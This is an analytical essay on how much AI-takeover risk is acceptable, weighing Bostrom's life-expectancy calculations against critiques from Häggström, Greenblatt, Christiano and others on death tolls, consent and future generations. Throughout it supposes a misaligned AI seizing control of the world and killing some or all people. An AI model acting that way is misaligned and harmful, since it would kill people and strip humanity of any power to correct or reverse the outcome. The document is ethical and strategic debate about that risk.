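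The AI's reliability matters even more. With a 1 per cent chance each year that it changes or fails and everyone dies, humanity would last about 100 years on average, a millionth of the 100 million years available, and the threshold would stay at 2 per cent. For humanity to last even half of that period on average, the yearly risk could be no more than about one in 60 million. An assurance of safety that would satisfy anyone now alive could therefore be worth almost nothing to this planner.

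### Killing 97 per cent to benefit the rest

When Bostrom reads the probability of doom as the share of humanity that dies, his formula gives two very different choices the same value. One is a 97 per cent chance that everyone dies and a 3 per cent chance that everyone lives another 1,400 years. The other is to kill 97 per cent of people for certain and give the rest another 1,400 years. Both give an average of 42 years, more than the 40 people have now, so both are acceptable under the formula. One critic called the second deal horrible and expected nearly everyone to agree.

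The critic then argued that anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should prefer the deal to the gamble, because the surviving 3 per cent can have descendants, whereas the gamble will probably end humanity. So if the deal is horrible, the gamble must be too.

Bostrom replied that the formula shows only when a launch would raise life expectancy, not that the risk is acceptable. He explicitly adopts the standpoint of existing people, and says the analysis does not on its own support any particular policy. He had also meant to study the impersonal standpoint, which counts possible future people, but left it for later work that "might never get done". He thinks it is worth working out what one standpoint implies even if the right view of ethics combines several.

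This is a good answer to the charge that Bostrom recommends killing 97 per cent of people. It doesn't show that the standpoint gives sensible answers about existing people, who are also the ones the deal would kill. Bostrom points out that his later models include diminishing returns to longer life, but these change the number more than the kind of trade. With the curvature he uses, applied to total years, the simple formula would still justify killing 92 per cent of people. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and research removes 5 per cent of what remains each year, the best choice under his timing model is to wait about nine years and launch when the risk has fallen to 32 per cent. The same calculation would justify killing 32 per cent of people at that point so that the rest could live longer.

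He also argues that killing people in a lottery may differ morally from allowing technology to advance, even if the consequences are the same. Many people would agree, but the distinction is a better defense for someone who declines to ban AI than for a company that launches an AI it expects to kill a third of humanity.

Giving extra weight to whoever ends up worst off could rule out the deal, because in a takeover that spares some people, the worst off would be those the AI killed, whatever their lives had been like before. Bostrom instead considers giving extra weight to people who are old, sick or poor before the launch. They have the least to lose and the most to gain, so this favours launching sooner.

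Some people may not find a gamble more acceptable because it would leave survivors. Bostrom notes that some people object to unequal outcomes even when everyone had the same chance. They might prefer a risk that everyone shares to a takeover that kills half of humanity and makes the other half rich. People who care most about future generations would prefer the takeover, because it leaves survivors.

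### Consent to a future without power

Bostrom uses the comparison of a patient facing risky surgery, but that patient can refuse, and the surgeon doesn't operate on everyone else as well. Häggström instead imagines a taxi driver who asks the passengers whether to jump an opening bridge, which would save five minutes but carry a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone in the car.

If each of the world's eight billion people had a veto, one refusal could stop any large project. If they didn't, some people would face the risk without being able to opt out, and the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson thinks it would be wrong to call that informed consent. Häggström therefore asks for collective consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. He later suggested that a solid majority of the world's population would be a reasonable minimum, and he criticised Bostrom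 for not mentioning consent.

People who want AI soon can answer that nobody consented to a delay either. About 170,000 people die every day, and some of those who die during a pause might have lived if the AI had worked. This is a serious loss, and voters who ignored it would not be well informed. But a pause lets the people still alive reverse their decision later, which a takeover would not.

If an AI might spare people, their consent to the risk of dying is not enough, because they would also be risking their ability to decide anything about the world's future. A majority can normally reverse its decisions, but after a takeover neither it nor its children, who had no vote, could reverse this one. People who voted to accept the risk would also not be agreeing to any particular terms of AI rule, since nobody could say beforehand whether it would mean a shelter or a life of luxury.

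This objection would remain even if the outcome were good. In some of the cases in the previous section, the planner accepts any risk because the survivors would live at least as well as people without AI. But someone who became richer and lived longer because others had exposed them to a takeover could still complain that nobody had asked them. The complaint would probably seem weaker to a person whom the AI's medicine had saved from dying the following year, but not to someone who cared more about political freedom than about a longer life.

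### Whether this should change what people do

*Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* treats the exact death toll as mostly irrelevant to people's decisions, because even without extinction, humans would lose power and the future would probably be much less good. One of Greenblatt's readers agreed that the estimates would not change their strategy, because even very optimistic assumptions left a risk they considered unacceptable.

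Yet in some of the models, the highest acceptable risk of takeover depends heavily on whether a takeover kills 25 per cent of people or 90 per cent. The table gives that risk, assuming that survivors in Jones's scenarios live on $40,000 a year and survivors in Bostrom's have 40 years left to live.

| Who or what counts | 90% die | 25% die |
|---|---|---|
| Existing people, Jones's model, γ = 2 | 5.4% | 14% |
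| Existing people, Jones's model, log utility | 38% | 62% |
| Existing people, Bostrom's years of life | 97.4% | 99.3% |
| Resources, if a century's wait would make AI safe | 1 in 50 million | 1 in 50 million |

At γ = 2, someone who puts the chance of a takeover at 10 per cent would reject the AI in the first case and accept it in the second. Someone who puts the chance at 2 per cent would accept it in both cases, and someone who puts it at 50 per cent would reject it in both. Greenblatt is therefore right about people who are fairly sure the risk is very high or very low, and about people who care mainly about the distant future. He is less clearly right about a planner who counts existing people and thinks the risk is moderate.

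A commenter on Christiano's argument worried that readers in this group might conclude that a misaligned AI had a 50 per cent chance of killing them and a 50 per cent chance of giving them a long and happy life in a small utopia. They might then selfishly prefer this gamble to stopping AI and dying of old age. In Bostrom's model, the gamble would be better for them if survivors had 95 years left, like the rich but powerless people described earlier.

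Christiano replied that he objected to predictions of near-certain death because they were wrong, whether or not they were too alarming. He thought that losing control of the future with a 50 per cent chance of dying was about 70 per cent as alarming as losing it with a 90 per cent chance. That difference seemed tiny to him compared with whether people believed a takeover could happen at all. The commenter was puzzled, since a 95 per cent risk ought to be nearly twice as alarming as a 50 per cent one. Another participant suggested that the lower figure might motivate people more, because they would feel they had a better chance of changing the outcome.

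Christiano's view is probably the right one for deciding whether to take the danger seriously, but the commenter is probably right about the decision to launch. The selfish argument, however, needs more than survival, and an AI with a trace of kindness wouldn't necessarily give survivors a small utopia. If they lived only the 40 years they can expect now, the reader would no longer prefer a certain takeover to stopping AI.

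Häggström's criticism of the case for speed doesn't depend on how many people a takeover would kill. He accuses Bostrom of a motte-and-bailey, which means advancing a bold claim and retreating to a modest one when challenged. Bostrom can let the calculations encourage haste and then say they only show what follows from one perspective. Häggström thinks Bostrom is responsible for publishing that perspective first, when a misaligned AI might arrive before he publishes the other. The accusation is somewhat unfair, since the paper has "existing people" in its title, but readers can remember a limit of 97 per cent more easily than the assumptions behind it.

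Häggström had earlier called arguments about people in the far future an impractical detour, since AI might kill everyone now alive by 2030. The two positions are compatible, because he thinks the danger to living people is sufficient reason to stop. Bostrom's calculations directly challenge that reason, so future generations matter more to this dispute than Häggström's remark suggests. Including survivors with 40 years left to live barely changes Bostrom's limit of 97 per cent, but counting later generations puts the limit between 2 and 6 per cent in the example based on Aaronson's figure.
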